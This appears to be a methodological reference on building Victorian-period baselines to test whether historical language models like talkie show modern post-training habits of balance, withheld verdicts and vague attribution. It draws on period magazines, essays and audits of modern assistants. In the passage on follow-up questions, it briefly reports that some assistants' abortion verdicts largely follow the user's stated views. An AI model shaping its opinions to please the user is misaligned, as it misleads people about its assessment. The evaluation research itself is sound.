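Two *Answers to Correspondents* columns from 1883–4 give a better idea of proportions. They appeared in *The Girl's Own Paper*, a Religious Tract Society magazine for girls and young women, and contain about 130 replies. Nearly all are directions, facts, rulings or reprimands. The editor tells one reader to clean her brushes with flour, another that "vaws" is an outdated way to say "vase", and three girls only that they are very silly.

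Four replies deal openly with disagreement.

| Correspondent | Subject | What the editor did |
|---|---|---|
| Rosalie | The origin of lace-making | Reported that one authority credits a woman in Saxony in 1561 and another dates it to 1320 in Flanders and France, and did not choose |
| Old Crotchety | A cure for "stammering" at the piano | Set the magazine's advice to stop practising beside the reader's advice to play harder pieces, and let sufferers choose |
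| Ella Wright | The round towers of Ireland | Called their age and use "long a vexed question", then decided that Druids built them for sacred fires |
| Tomy | Apparently a religious controversy | Declined to discuss it |

If a balanced reply is one that sets out at least two opposing views, with or without a verdict, the first three qualify, which is about 2 per cent of the total. That figure is a poor baseline for capital punishment. None of the three replies concerns morals or politics, and the figure is low largely because readers wrote in about knitting and handwriting.

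In the most surprising reply, to Tomy, the editor declines to take up subjects on which "conflicting opinions are held by religious persons" who are equally consistent and deserve equal respect. A tester who found that sentence in a historical model's output might blame a modern judge. It is an authentic period refusal, but it needs its own label because the editor never says what the conflicting opinions are. The editor was not always so cautious about religion. In the later column, The Girl's Own Paper told a reader who signed herself Unhappy Fannie that faith and works cannot be separated, a subject Christians had argued about for centuries.

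### Notes and Queries

William John Thoms founded the weekly *Notes and Queries* in 1849 so that readers could answer one another's questions. *A Virtual Victorian Community* (2000) follows one exchange from 1850 about when a woman was last burned at the stake in London. Scholars suggested dates from old books and newspapers and settled on about 1788. A reader calling himself Octogenarius then wrote that he had been there, and gave the date as 13 March 1789.

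Contributors usually signed their replies, more often with initials or a pen-name than a full name. The contents list of an 1851 issue of Notes and Queries names some of them, such as W. D'Oyly Bayley. Each writer usually defended one answer, and readers saw the disagreement only when they compared the replies.

The balance rate therefore depends on what the tester counts. Suppose six readers answer a query and propose three different dates, each defending only his own. The exchange as a whole is balanced, but none of the six replies is. Single replies are the better comparison because a chat model writes one reply at a time, but the tester should also record the rate for whole exchanges, because a model may have trained on the complete page and learned to merge the replies. An 1854 issue of Notes and Queries also has a section of "Minor Queries with Answers", which is closer to a chat in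 form.

Even so, Notes and Queries is of limited use for moral questions. Thoms had a policy against religious or polemical material that would invite pointless dispute. After a bitter quarrel about Shakespeare scholarship in 1853 and 1854, he also refused contributions he thought ungentlemanly. This made the magazine a poor place to argue about capital punishment, although its readers could disagree for months about questions such as how to pronounce the poet Cowper's name.

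### Manuals, encyclopaedias and ministers

Household and etiquette manuals answered questions that nobody had sent in. Mussell (2020), in *Confused and Ill-Arranged*, describes Enquire Within, a miscellany of domestic advice in numbered paragraphs that made sense as a whole only once it had an index. An entry in such a manual might read like this invented one:

> To take ink out of linen. Rub the spot with salt and lemon-juice, and lay it in the sun. Another way: steep it in new milk.

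The entry gives two remedies, but nobody is arguing against either, so it doesn't count as balance.

Encyclopaedia entries are longer and more likely to mention a dispute, but they can also be openly partisan. The physician Charles Creighton used the entry on vaccination in the ninth edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica to argue against the practice, while the entry in the eleventh edition supported it. Someone who consulted both would find two sides, as in Notes and Queries, but each entry supported only one.

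In Parliament, members put questions to ministers, who answered for the government, separately from the debates in which members argued at length. In an invented example, a member asks whether the Home Secretary will bring in a Bill to abolish capital punishment. The minister could reply that the government has no such intention, or that the subject is receiving attention. The second reply gives neither a verdict nor the arguments on each side, and the minister uses it to postpone a decision rather than to leave one to the questioner.

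The frequencies in the table are rough judgments from examples such as these, and a tester should replace them with counts.

| Genre | Usual reply | How often and how does it weigh sides? |
|---|---|---|
| Catechisms and school question books | A fact, definition or moral judgment to memorise | Rarely |
| Answers to correspondents | A direction, fact or ruling | Seldom; the editor may cite rival authorities or refuse the subject |
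| Notes and Queries | One reader's answer, with evidence | Often across several replies, seldom within one |
| Etiquette and household manuals | A direction | Rarely; alternatives are usually methods, not opinions |
| Encyclopaedia entries | An account of the subject | Sometimes, often with the contributor's own view |
| Answers to parliamentary questions | A fact or a statement of policy | Rarely; the minister may postpone a decision |

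### From old pages to a sample

A tester can build the baseline in six steps.

1. Fix the questions and write down what counts as a balanced answer.
2. Search period texts for replies to those questions. Where there are none, look for replies to similar questions that were equally open or settled at the time.
3. Match the replies to the model's answers on genre, decade, country and length.
4. Remove anything that later editors, libraries or websites have added.
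5. Mix the period replies with the model's answers and have readers label them all without knowing which are which.
6. Report the share of balanced replies separately for each genre.

The search should use words for the subject, such as "hanging" or "gallows". Searching for "both sides" or "on the other hand" would find mostly balanced replies and inflate their rate. Anthologies can distort the rate too. The reply to Ada comes from a collection that a later writer put together for amusement, and such a collector has good reason to prefer stern replies to careful ones. Sampling from complete volumes avoids this and gives the original date instead of the reprint's.

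Many columns leave out the reader's letter. Constructing Scientific Communities' *'Immortality of a Week'* notes that nineteenth-century periodicals of all types did this. The question is sometimes clear from the answer, as with Ada. Where it isn't, as with Tomy, the reply may show how an editor refused a subject, but the tester can't match it to a particular question.

Matching the baseline to a model by country requires checking where the model's training text came from. Luo and colleagues took almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus from Harvard Library's collections, which lean towards American publications, so a baseline made only of London magazines would be a poor match.

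Length matters because a short reply has little room for a second opinion. When a reader of The Girl's Own Paper asked about "shall" and "will", the editor said it was impossible to go into the question "in so small a space" and gave her a rule instead. If the model's answers run to 150 words and the period replies to 30, some of the difference in balance may come from length alone. The tester can restrict the comparison to replies of similar length, or collect a second set of model answers limited to two or three sentences.

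Digitised pages often carry later additions. Project Gutenberg's copy of an 1899 issue of *The Girl's Own Paper* begins with a table of contents that the transcriber added. An online copy of the Canterbury Provincial Gazette's *Examination Questions*, from 1868, has a passage headed "LLM interpretation of page content" beneath the original text, so a tester who copied the whole page would put a modern model's prose into the period baseline.

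Before labelling, the tester should also remove features that would identify the period replies, such as pen-names in capitals, page numbers and scanning errors. The sample must be reasonably large. If 2 of 40 replies in a genre are balanced, the sample rate is 5 per cent, but even with random sampling the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent.

### How the mix of genres changes the expected rate

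Suppose a tester labels the replies and finds balance in 5 per cent of those in manuals, 15 per cent in correspondence columns and 60 per cent in debate books (these numbers are invented). The expected rate for a mixed baseline is the average of these rates, weighted by each genre's share of the sample.

| Baseline | Calculation | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|
| Half manuals, half columns | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 | 10% |
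| Half manuals, half debate books | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 60 | 32.5% |

Suppose that a historical model gives both sides in 30 per cent of its answers. That is three times the rate expected from the baseline with columns, and a good reason to suspect modern training. But it is slightly below the rate for period writers in the baseline with debate books. The results differ only because the tester replaced the columns with debate books.

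No single mix of genres is correct, so the rate for each genre should appear beside any combined figure. For questions users ask in conversation, the correspondence column is usually the fairest main comparison, because its editor was also answering one person. Debate books give a high estimate. If a model presents both sides more often than they do, the choice of genre can't explain the excess.

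### Which year the answers belong to

A model's stated cutoff may not be enough to match a baseline to it by decade. The historian Benjamin Breen found that talkie-1930 often answers as if the year were much earlier. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he reports asking talkie "what year is it?" 100 times. The median answer was about 1860, some seventy years before the cutoff. When he asked who was president of the United States, one answer named Hoover and another named Buchanan, with Lincoln as his expected successor.

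A baseline from 1930 may therefore be wrong for talkie. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that period writers balanced 10 per cent of their replies to some question in the 1860s and 40 per cent in the 1920s, and that the model balances 25 per cent. That rate would seem too high for the 1860s and too low for the 1920s. But if, judging by the people and laws they mention, 60 per cent of the model's answers belong to the 1860s and the rest to the 1920s, the expected rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40, or 22 per cent, which is close to the model's 25 per cent.

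Breen's median can't simply replace the cutoff, because the year a model gives for the present may differ from the period of its opinions about hanging or the tariff. He also found that a more modern prompt produced a result nearer the 1920s. It is safer to calculate the baseline for several decades and see whether the conclusion changes.

Breen also thinks the manuals used in talkie's post-training shaped its conversational character. He says the base model's knowledge of the 1920s is perfectly good, but the chat version sounds closer to a late Victorian parlour. One of the manuals, Beadle's etiquette book, dates from 1859. Breen's comparison is informal and doesn't measure balance, but it suggests that training on the manuals may have led talkie to give directions as well as to sound Victorian.

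A match with the baseline is weaker evidence of period origin than it looks, because training stages with opposite effects could hide modern influence. For example, a base model might give both sides in 15 per cent of its answers, training on manuals might lower the figure to 8 per cent, and a modern judge might then raise it back to 15. A tester who compared the finished model with correspondence columns that also gave both sides 15 per cent of the time would find nothing wrong, although the judge had nearly doubled the rate.

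### A questioner from another century

No period text records a conversation with a modern questioner. The editor of The Girl's Own Paper knew roughly who was writing in and shared most of his readers' assumptions about religion and conduct, so he could tell a girl to obey her mother without defending the advice. He might have given more reasons, and more of the opposing case, to someone who found those assumptions strange.

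The magazine also refused to answer correspondents in less than a fortnight, while a chat user can object at once and ask again. A period column can therefore serve as a baseline for the first answer, but it offers little guidance on how a Victorian would have responded to several objections within minutes.

A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem, but the tester can check how much the situation matters by putting each question to the model twice, once in plain modern form and once as a letter to a magazine of the period. If the balance largely disappears in the letter version, the model's two-sided answers depend on how the question is presented, and the tester should not compare the plain version directly with the columns.

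## Does the answer reach a verdict?

A baseline shows how often period writers gave both sides, but answers that do so can end very differently. The imagined essay on hanging ends with a rule for the law, while the assistant's reply leaves the matter to the reader's values. A tester can record the verdict of each answer from the model and the period sample. If an answer has no verdict, the tester records that and the reason given for not deciding.

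### Marking the verdict

Four marks cover most answers. The examples are invented.

| Mark | Example, on capital punishment |
|---|---|
| Decides | The law should keep the gallows for murder. |
| Decides with reservations | The law should keep the gallows, though I should be glad to see other methods tried. |
| Hands the decision to a named authority | Parliament must settle this when the Commissioners have reported. |
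| Leaves the question open | Much may be urged for the gallows, and much against it. |

A reply that refuses to discuss the subject without setting out any sides, like the one to Tomy in The Girl's Own Paper, needs a separate mark for "no answer".

The named authority has to be a person or body, other than the reader, with the power to settle the matter, such as Parliament or a court. "Every man must consult his own conscience" leaves the question open, because different readers will settle it differently.

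An answer can also reach a verdict without saying "I think". *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), an audit of six modern assistants, has a separate category for answers that state one side as simply correct. Most of the rulings in *The Girl's Own Paper* would belong in that category, and on this scale they count as decisions.

Timoneda classes an answer that describes the sides and endorses none as a refusal, reasoning that declining to judge is different from holding a moderate view. But under the same scheme, an assistant that says, as its own opinion, that both sides have real merit has taken a position. In this report, that answer would count as open, because it doesn't say what should be done about the gallows.

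Such choices can change a result greatly. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of how models write about Swedish election issues, counted neutral texts separately from refusals and classed only 0.9 per cent of Claude's texts as refusals. Timoneda's figure for Claude on abortion is 92 per cent. The two studies used different tasks as well as different definitions, so neither number measures how often Claude omits a verdict in general.

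### Sir Roger and the agnostic

A missing verdict is poor evidence of modern training, because English writers had been withholding verdicts for two centuries before talkie's cutoff. Joseph Addison joked about the habit in a 1711 Spectator paper, included in *The Coverley Papers, From 'The Spectator'*. Two companions ask Sir Roger de Coverley, a country knight, to settle whether one of them could be sued for fishing in part of a river. He hears them both, pauses as if to avoid judging rashly, and says that "much might be said on both sides", which satisfies both men because neither "found himself in the wrong by it".

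Later that day they stop at an inn whose landlord, once a servant of the family, has put Sir Roger's portrait on the sign. Sir Roger has it repainted as a Saracen's head and asks the narrator whether it still looks more like him than a Saracen. The narrator has just recognised his friend under the new whiskers but is too polite to say so. He keeps a straight face and replies that much might be said on both sides.

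Six days earlier Addison had sincerely suspended judgment. He wrote that a man should "stand neuter" on some subjects, including witchcraft. Reports of it came from every nation in Europe, but mostly from credulous places and about people of "crazed imagination", so he would wait for more certain accounts. He believed that witchcraft had existed in general, but he credited no particular case. He ended the paper with pity for the poor old women whom villages brand as witches, so he had no doubt about how people should treat them.

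T. H. Huxley gave the principled refusal to reach a verdict its name, agnosticism. In "Agnosticism", an essay of February 1889 reproduced on the web page *Active Skepticism*, he recalls that nearly everyone else in the Metaphysical Society was an "-ist". Without a label of his own, he felt like the fox who had lost his tail, so he invented "agnostic". Young, in *The Origin of the Word Agnostic*, dates the word to the spring of 1869 but notes that Hutton placed its origin at a party in Knowles's house before the society existed. In *Agnosticism*, from a symposium of 1884, Huxley applied the word to people who, like himself, confessed to being "hopelessly ignorant" about various matters on which metaphysicians and theologians pronounced.

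In his 1889 essay, Huxley argues that in matters of the intellect a man should follow his reason as far as it will take him, and should not pretend that a conclusion is certain when nobody has demonstrated it or could. He calls this a method, not a creed, and adds that new discoveries may prove tomorrow what is unproven today. The method also allowed him to reach verdicts, and in the same essay he declares his "total disbelief" in the Gospel story of the demons that entered a herd of swine.

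Huxley had to defend himself for not deciding. The Principal of King's College called the new word "agnostic" a "mere evasion", and a bishop spoke of "cowardly agnosticism", which Mallock used as the title of a reply to Huxley. A modern assistant that declines to decide seldom writes as if it will be attacked for this, and usually gives its reasons in a clause at most.

### Reasons for not deciding

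The reason in that clause is often more informative than the missing verdict. The examples in this table are again invented.

| Ground | Example | What would end the suspension? | Period case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | The returns are too few to show whether hanging deters. | Better evidence | Addison on witchcraft; Huxley |
| Another person's office | It is for the jury to say. | That person's decision | A judge's summing-up |
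| Politeness | Much might be said on both sides. | A more private conversation | Sir Roger |
| The reader's values | It depends on how you weigh justice and mercy. | The reader's own choice | Huxley on personal ideals, but only partly |

Some answers give no ground at all. Askew's entries simply stop, and the tester should record that too, instead of guessing at a motive.

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument from values in mathematical form. It scores each possible answer by adding up what it does for several aims, each multiplied by a weight, and points out that the question seldom fixes the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the gallows earns 8 points for public safety and 2 for mercy, while abolition earns 4 and 9. A reader who gives safety a weight of 0.8 and mercy 0.2 gets these totals:

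- keep: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8
- abolish: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.0

With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are 4.4 and 7.0, and abolition wins. The paper concludes that a model that names one answer uses weights the user never supplied, so hedging may be the more correct reply rather than an evasion.

Addison's doubt about witchcraft was different because more reliable reports would have changed the points to be weighed, and he said he was waiting for them. If a model hedges because it is an open question how much weight each point deserves, no new report could settle the matter. That reasoning would also justify more hedging than assistants actually do. The weighting is just as open in a question about slavery, yet OpenAI tells its models to condemn slavery plainly.

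There seems to be no count of how often period print appealed to each person's values, so we can't assume that the appeal was rare before 1913 or 1930. The closest cases are mixed. Huxley allows that a man may find his ethical ideal in the Jesus of the Gospels and live by it ("Who shall or can forbid him?"), but adds that such faith is no evidence about what really happened. St Paul, whom preachers quoted constantly, wrote of holy days and diet, "Let every man be fully persuaded in his own mind." From 1898 English law excused parents from having a child vaccinated if they conscientiously believed that it would harm the child's health, which was a belief about a fact. Period readers therefore knew the idea of leaving a matter to the individual. But these examples concern a man's own faith, diet or child, whereas the modern reply applies the idea to whether the State should hang murderers.

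That difference is suggestive, and a tester can check it against the baseline by recording the reason given in every period reply that leaves its question open. There may not be many such replies. If a sample contains ten and none appeals to the reader's values, the true share that do could still plausibly be as high as about 30 per cent.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of answers shaped by modern post-training leave a question open, compared with 30 per cent of period answers. With equal starting odds, an open ending raises the probability of a modern origin from 50 to 70 per cent. Suppose also that 50 per cent of the modern answers leave the question open with an appeal to values, compared with 3 per cent of the period ones. The probability that an answer with this kind of ending is modern is then 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.03), or about 94 per cent. If the period figure were 15 per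 cent instead of 3, the probability would be only about 77 per cent.

### Drawing out a verdict

A model that leaves a question open in a long answer may readily give a verdict in a short one. *Time Machine Experiments* describes how to get short verdicts from talkie and GPT-5.5.

1. The researchers started from about 420 old survey wordings and a shortlist of 44 items from the American General Social Survey. They kept 12, on subjects that include capital punishment, contraception and police permits for guns.
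2. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is _, because _".
3. They asked the model to fill the first blank with a one-word judgment.
4. They put that word into a second prompt, which ended "The reason is that" and allowed twelve words. When the prompt ended with "because", talkie tended to repeat its verdict as its reason.
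5. They repeated this 25 times for each item with random sampling, and once more taking the likeliest word at every step.

The repetition was necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The reasons were almost never the same twice, but the verdicts could be counted as for or against, and the researchers generally chose a typical answer from the majority side. On the death penalty, the answer they chose for talkie was "justifiable", because murder is so dreadful a crime "that it cannot be too severely punished". The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve items.

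In 94 draws, GPT-5.5 took no side and judged the question instead of the practice, as a word like "debatable" does. The researchers then allowed it only two values, for and against. They don't report how often talkie took no side, and they had already dropped sentences that talkie did not complete with an evaluation. The study therefore can't show that talkie takes sides more readily than GPT-5.5, though readers might easily think it does.

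It is also unclear which version of talkie produced the verdicts. One appendix describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning, while another calls the system that participants used instruction-tuned. The developers' list, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes both kinds. Post-training, and the modern judge used in it, could have influenced the verdict on hanging only if the instruction-tuned version produced it.

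In the experiment, 240 people predicted the verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5 and talked with that model. They also rated how much people a century ago valued being good. The rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7 among those assigned to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those assigned to GPT-5.5. This measures how the conversation affected the participants, and a model with contaminated opinions might have had a similar effect.

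A prompt that tests for balance should let the model decline to pick a side. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 language models for their preferences and included "equal preference" and "depends" among the options. The models chose one of those two between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. A forced choice would have turned all of those answers into verdicts.

The short prompt is most useful when its results are compared with those of the long one. Suppose a model leaves capital punishment open in 60 of 100 long answers but picks "undecided" in only 10 of 100 when limited to one word. Its long answers then omit a preference that appears in its short ones. This would be expected if post-training had taught the model to hedge in long answers. But a model that had learned Askew's columns as the proper form for a long answer could produce the same figures, so the tester still has to look at the grounds.

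### talkie on a second world war

One of talkie's best-known answers, on whether a second world war was coming, shows how the marks work on real text. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and the nations had had enough of war. The answer then warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe and of possible quarrels between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. It added that a spark might fall at any moment and that peace depended on a "multitude of factors".

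This answer reaches a verdict, but with such heavy reservations that a hasty reader might mark it as open. Sir Roger's two companions suggest a check: whether anyone would be wrong according to the answer. A man who had predicted war in 1930 would be, because the model answered no and gave a reason. If the answer had listed only the dangers and the hopes, he could have gone away as content as the two companions did.

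The reservations come from uncertainty about events, and nothing in the quoted text depends on the reader's values. Such hedging would suit a cautious newspaper editor of 1930 as well as an assistant. The question calls for a forecast, which even a writer with firm opinions may hedge, so it is a weaker test than a question about what the law should be.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that details of the Second World War leaked into talkie, which complicates this reading a little. If talkie had drawn on those details here, it should have said yes. Some leaked text could still have contributed to the list of dangers, but a writer in the 1920s could have worried about Italy and Yugoslavia without hindsight, because the two countries had quarrelled over Fiume. One published answer also doesn't show how often talkie says no, so the tester would have to ask many times to find out.

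### Asking again

When an answer leaves a question open, the tester can follow up with "Which do you yourself hold?" This invites an opinion but still allows the model to reply that it has none or that the evidence is too thin.

Timoneda used firmer follow-ups with modern assistants. The scripted user asked whether abortion should be legal, said he was not looking for a debate, and then asked for a straight answer without different points of view. When the user had revealed nothing about himself, GPT-5.5 withheld a view in 2 per cent of its answers, while the other five systems did so in 98 to 100 per cent. Google's Gemma began with long accounts of both sides and, when pressed, said the question had no objective answer. Claude Opus 4.8 never gave a view in these conversations. It is later than the models used to train talkie, but the result supports treating abortion as a question that Claude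 leaves open.

The figure for GPT-5.5 suggests that a verdict is not reliable evidence that an answer comes from the period. A developer who used GPT-5.5 as a judge might train a historical model to give firm, modern answers to questions about abortion.

A model's verdict may also depend on who is asking. On a scale where 10 means that abortion should be legal in all cases, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for users who had expressed strongly liberal views and 4.8 for those who had expressed strongly conservative ones. Grok 3, an earlier version of xAI's assistant, seldom took a position until it was asked a second time for a direct answer. It then gave one to 56 per cent of strongly liberal users, and its answers also largely followed the user's side. A tester should therefore use a new conversation for each test and reveal no opinion in the prompt.

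If a historical model moves from an open answer to a verdict, the open ending depended on the prompt. The change doesn't show that the model had a verdict all along and a modern habit kept it from giving one. The model may have complied with a request for an opinion, and post-training seems to have made talkie easier to sway. A period form of balanced argument could also give way to a verdict. Sir Roger presumably had a view about the fishing, and a debater who closed politely might tell a friend afterwards which side he favoured.

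An answer that leaves the question open is just as hard to classify without the reasons given for it. When pressed for an answer, Huxley repeated that nobody had the evidence, so an answer that gives this reason follows a period pattern. A statement that the model has no personal views on any subject more likely comes from modern training, because period writers who withheld an opinion usually had one.

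A control helps separate the effect of the question from the effect of a second turn. The tester can take 100 open answers and follow half of them with "Which do you yourself hold?" and the other half with "Pray continue." If 35 of the first 50 conversations produce a verdict and 20 of the other 50 do, only the difference of 30 percentage points is due to asking for an opinion, because the second group reached its verdicts just by continuing. When an answer does reach a verdict, the tester should also ask what can be said on the other side. If the model abandons its verdicts as readily as it gives them, the follow-ups are measuring how easily it gives way.

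## Who is said to hold each view?

Two answers can both leave the question of capital punishment open but attribute the arguments differently. One may cite Beccaria as an opponent and Fitzjames Stephen as a defender, while the other mentions only that some people object and others approve. Attribution, meaning how an answer identifies who holds a view, is therefore worth recording alongside the verdict.

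### A scale of attribution

The scale runs from the most specific holder of a view to the vaguest. The examples are invented.

| Level | Who holds the view? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named person or work | Beccaria contends that the gallows hardens the crowd. |
| 2 | A named party or sect | The Quakers would abolish the penalty altogether. |
| 3 | An office in a proceeding | The honourable member opposite says that juries shrink from convicting. |
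| 4 | An imagined objector | It may be objected that a jury can err. |
| 5 | Nobody in particular | It is said that the penalty deters. |
| 6 | Unnamed, matched groups | Some argue that it deters; others believe that it does not. |

The tester marks each side of an answer separately, because writers often treat the two differently. Macaulay named Gladstone as the holder of one view and argued the other side in his own voice. Arguing in one's own voice needs its own mark, and so does stating arguments without saying that anyone holds them, as Askew's columns do.

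A vague phrase can still identify someone. Members of the House of Commons refer to one another by constituency, so anyone with a list of members can find the name. In a judgment, "it is said" can refer just as clearly to one of the parties. A chat answer has no parties to a case, so the phrase may refer to nobody when a model uses it there.

### Unsigned reviews and impersonal phrases

Period writers used levels 4 and 5 freely, in the press as well as in sermons and judgments. Journalists had a particular reason to be impersonal, because few of them signed their work. ProQuest's *The Wellesley index to Victorian periodicals, 1824-1900* (2005) describes the vast majority of articles in Victorian periodicals as anonymous or pseudonymous. According to the Curran Index (2016), when scholars began to study these periodicals seriously in the 1950s, they could tell what opinions an article expressed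 but not whose they were.

Unsigned reviews concealed the reviewer more than the person he criticised. Macaulay's review was unsigned, but readers knew that it attacked Gladstone. Naming an opponent was harder for someone answering an unsigned article. He could attack "a writer in the Quarterly", or he could write "it has been contended" and leave readers to recognise the source.

The custom weakened during the century. The London Review of Books' *Anonymity* (2017) notes that journals were recruiting well-known writers such as Dickens and Thackeray, whose names were worth printing. The Fortnightly Review adopted signed articles when it started in 1865. Sarah Nash argues, in research summarised by The Fortnightly Review's *What's in a name?*, that a signed review expressed one person's judgment, whereas an unsigned one had represented a group's. Signing also made it possible for readers to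 dismiss criticism as personal opinion. So after 1865 a writer could more often name the person he was answering, but he could also keep using the impersonal phrasing of earlier decades.

The phrase "it is said" in a historical model's answer is therefore almost useless as a sign of modern training. A more promising sign is an answer that leaves the holders of both views unnamed, treats the views equally, and has a narrator who belongs to neither side.

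### The same answer with three attributions

In an invented answer near the start of this reference, many persons of judgment support the gallows, others oppose it, and every man must consult his own conscience. The versions below keep its two arguments and change who holds them. Each ends with the same sentence about conscience and scores one point for every feature present.

| Version | Both holders unnamed? | Equal treatment? | Narrator outside both? | Score |
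|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzjames Stephen held that the gallows restrains the violent; Beccaria, that it brutalises the public mind. | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| The gallows restrains the violent. It may be objected that it brutalises the public mind, and the objection has some force. | No, the narrator holds the first view | No | No | 0 |
| Some hold that the gallows restrains the violent; others contend that it brutalises the public mind. | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

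A tester who looked only for a verdict would mark all three versions as open, but they differ in how they attribute the views. In the second version, the narrator takes one side and concedes a point to the other, as a preacher might. The first version's score of 2 doesn't make it two-thirds modern, since an encyclopaedist of 1900 could easily have written it. Only the full score should be tested as a sign of modern framing.

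Even period texts can reach the full score, or come close. The reply to Tomy in The Girl's Own Paper names neither camp, treats them as equals and keeps the editor apart from both, though it doesn't set out their opinions. The baseline has to measure how often complete examples occur.

The next table gives invented rates for two-sided answers, to show why the tester should count the combination directly.

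| Feature | After modern post-training | In period writing |
|---|---|---|
| Both holders unnamed | 80% | 50% |
| Equal treatment | 80% | 40% |
| Narrator outside both | 75% | 30% |
| All three together | 60% | 12% |

If the two origins are equally likely beforehand, unnamed holders alone raise the probability of a modern origin to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.50), or about 62 per cent. All three features together raise it to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.12), or about 83 per cent. A tester who multiplied the three separate rates would get 48 per cent for modern answers and 6 per cent for period ones, and a probability of 89 per cent. That is too high because the features tend to occur together. A writer who stands outside a dispute is also likely to treat the sides alike, in any century.

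### Counting phrases by decade

A tester could search Hansard, the Corpus of Late Modern English Texts (CLMET), the Corpus of Historical American English and Google Books to see whether "some argue", "it has been objected" and "our opponents" became more or less common in print. In the following example, only the corpus sizes are real, and the phrase counts are placeholders until the tester runs the search.

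Luo and colleagues used 193 million tokens of Hansard and 31 million of CLMET. Imagine that "some argue" occurs 386 times in the first and 93 times in the second. Hansard has four times as many examples, but it is so much larger that the phrase is rarer there:

- Hansard: 386 / 193 = 2 per million tokens
- CLMET: 93 / 31 = 3 per million tokens

Doing the same division for each decade stops a decade with more text from seeming to use a phrase unusually often. It doesn't correct for changes in subject. If a corpus contains more politics in the 1880s than in the 1820s, phrases about opponents will probably become more frequent even if nobody argues differently. Counting hits per hundred two-sided passages would avoid this, but someone has to find the passages first.

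Each search also needs several wordings, since a Victorian might write "some contend" or "there are those who hold". The tester then has to read a sample of the hits, because "Some argue that the gallows deters" may open an even-handed survey or come just before a sentence calling those people fools. In Hansard, an impersonal phrase may be the reporter's and not the member's, because until 1909 reporters often condensed speeches into the third person.

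Linguists have studied related features of the period's prose. Puente Castelo and Mónaco examined "might" as a softening device in scientific writing of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Crespo (2026), in *Constructing the Scientific Self*, studied modal verbs, writers' references to themselves, and boosters, which are words that strengthen a claim. This research concerns how firmly a writer commits to a view, not who holds it. A writer who says "The gallows might deter" is making a cautious claim of his own, while one who says "Some say that the gallows deters" attributes the claim to other people and may think them quite wrong. Puente Castelo and Mónaco list the acknowledgement of other authors' opinions separately from hedging, and a tester should also keep the two apart. Crespo's category of self-reference is also useful for the third feature, because a narrator who writes "I"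 or "we" is easier to place inside or outside a camp.

### Weasel words

Researchers have been trying to detect vague attribution automatically since well before chat assistants existed. Wikipedia's editors call phrases such as "some people say" weasel words and tag sentences that contain them. Ganter and Strube (2009), in *Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels*, used 437 of these tags as training data. Their first program scored each word by how often and how closely it came before a tag. The second also looked for three patterns: vague subjects such as "experts", passives such as "it is believed", and adverbs such as "probably".

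They measured success with the F-score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that deserved a flag with the share of deserving sentences that the program flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The two programs scored about the same, 0.70 and 0.68, on sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged. On sentences that four people had labelled by hand, the program with word scores alone fell to 0.59, while the one with patterns scored 0.69. Grammar therefore helped to find vague phrases that the editors had missed.

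A year later, 23 teams entered a competition to detect uncertain language. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) describe it in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* and suggest that a weasel phrase usually makes a reader ask "Who says that?" The highest score was 86.4 out of 100 on biology papers but only 60.2 on Wikipedia, where the winning system missed almost half of the uncertain sentences. Biologists seem to hedge with a fairly small set of words, while weasel phrases come in many forms.

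These programs would be bad at assessing a historical model because they detect vagueness, and would flag a judge's "it has been argued" as readily as an assistant's "critics argue". They also flag words such as "may", which don't attribute a view to anyone. People wrote all their examples, including 2,234 uncertain sentences among the 9,634 in the competition's Wikipedia test. The organisers looked for paragraphs with such phrases, so the share in ordinary articles was probably lower. People cited unnamed critics on the web, as well as in Victorian magazines, before modern assistants did. A detector can still save time by finding candidate sentences for a person to score.

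Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, an advice page that editors were still updating in October 2026, lists "Experts argue" and "Some critics argue" among the phrases to watch for in chatbot text. It warns that chatbots may credit many scholars with a view found in one source. It also describes a newer fault, in which chatbots that can search the web attribute such claims to named sources that don't make them. The editors give examples but no frequencies, and they look at encyclopaedia articles rather than conversations. Still, their observation is a reason not to treat names as proof of period origin. If assistants are moving from "critics argue" towards named critics, a historical model with a recent judge may learn to do so too.

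Post-training could also remove names found in the sources. The vocabulary rule for TypewriterLM's training answers allowed function words, including pronouns, that were not in the source passage. If it allowed "some" and "others", an answer could turn a passage in which two named men contend into "some contend" and "others contend". Comparing a sample of answers with their source passages would show how often this happened.

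### Checking the names

A model may name the wrong authorities. Luo and colleagues asked historical models to explain events from before their cutoffs and to give the year. The conversational version of talkie got both right for 34.5 per cent of events, TypewriterLM's better version for 6.2 per cent, GPT-1900 for 5.6 per cent and Mr. Chatterbox for 0.2 per cent. The questions covered events that a modern model could already recall, so they may reflect a modern idea of what matters, but the scores are still low.

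Post-training had raised talkie's figure from 2.9 per cent, but results on a different test went the other way. Underwood and colleagues checked whether models assigned a higher probability to the right answer to a question than to the wrong ones. On knowledge and inference, the base version of talkie did so for 44.0 per cent of questions and the conversational version for 25.1 per cent. Training in conversation may make a model better at producing an answer without making it better at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

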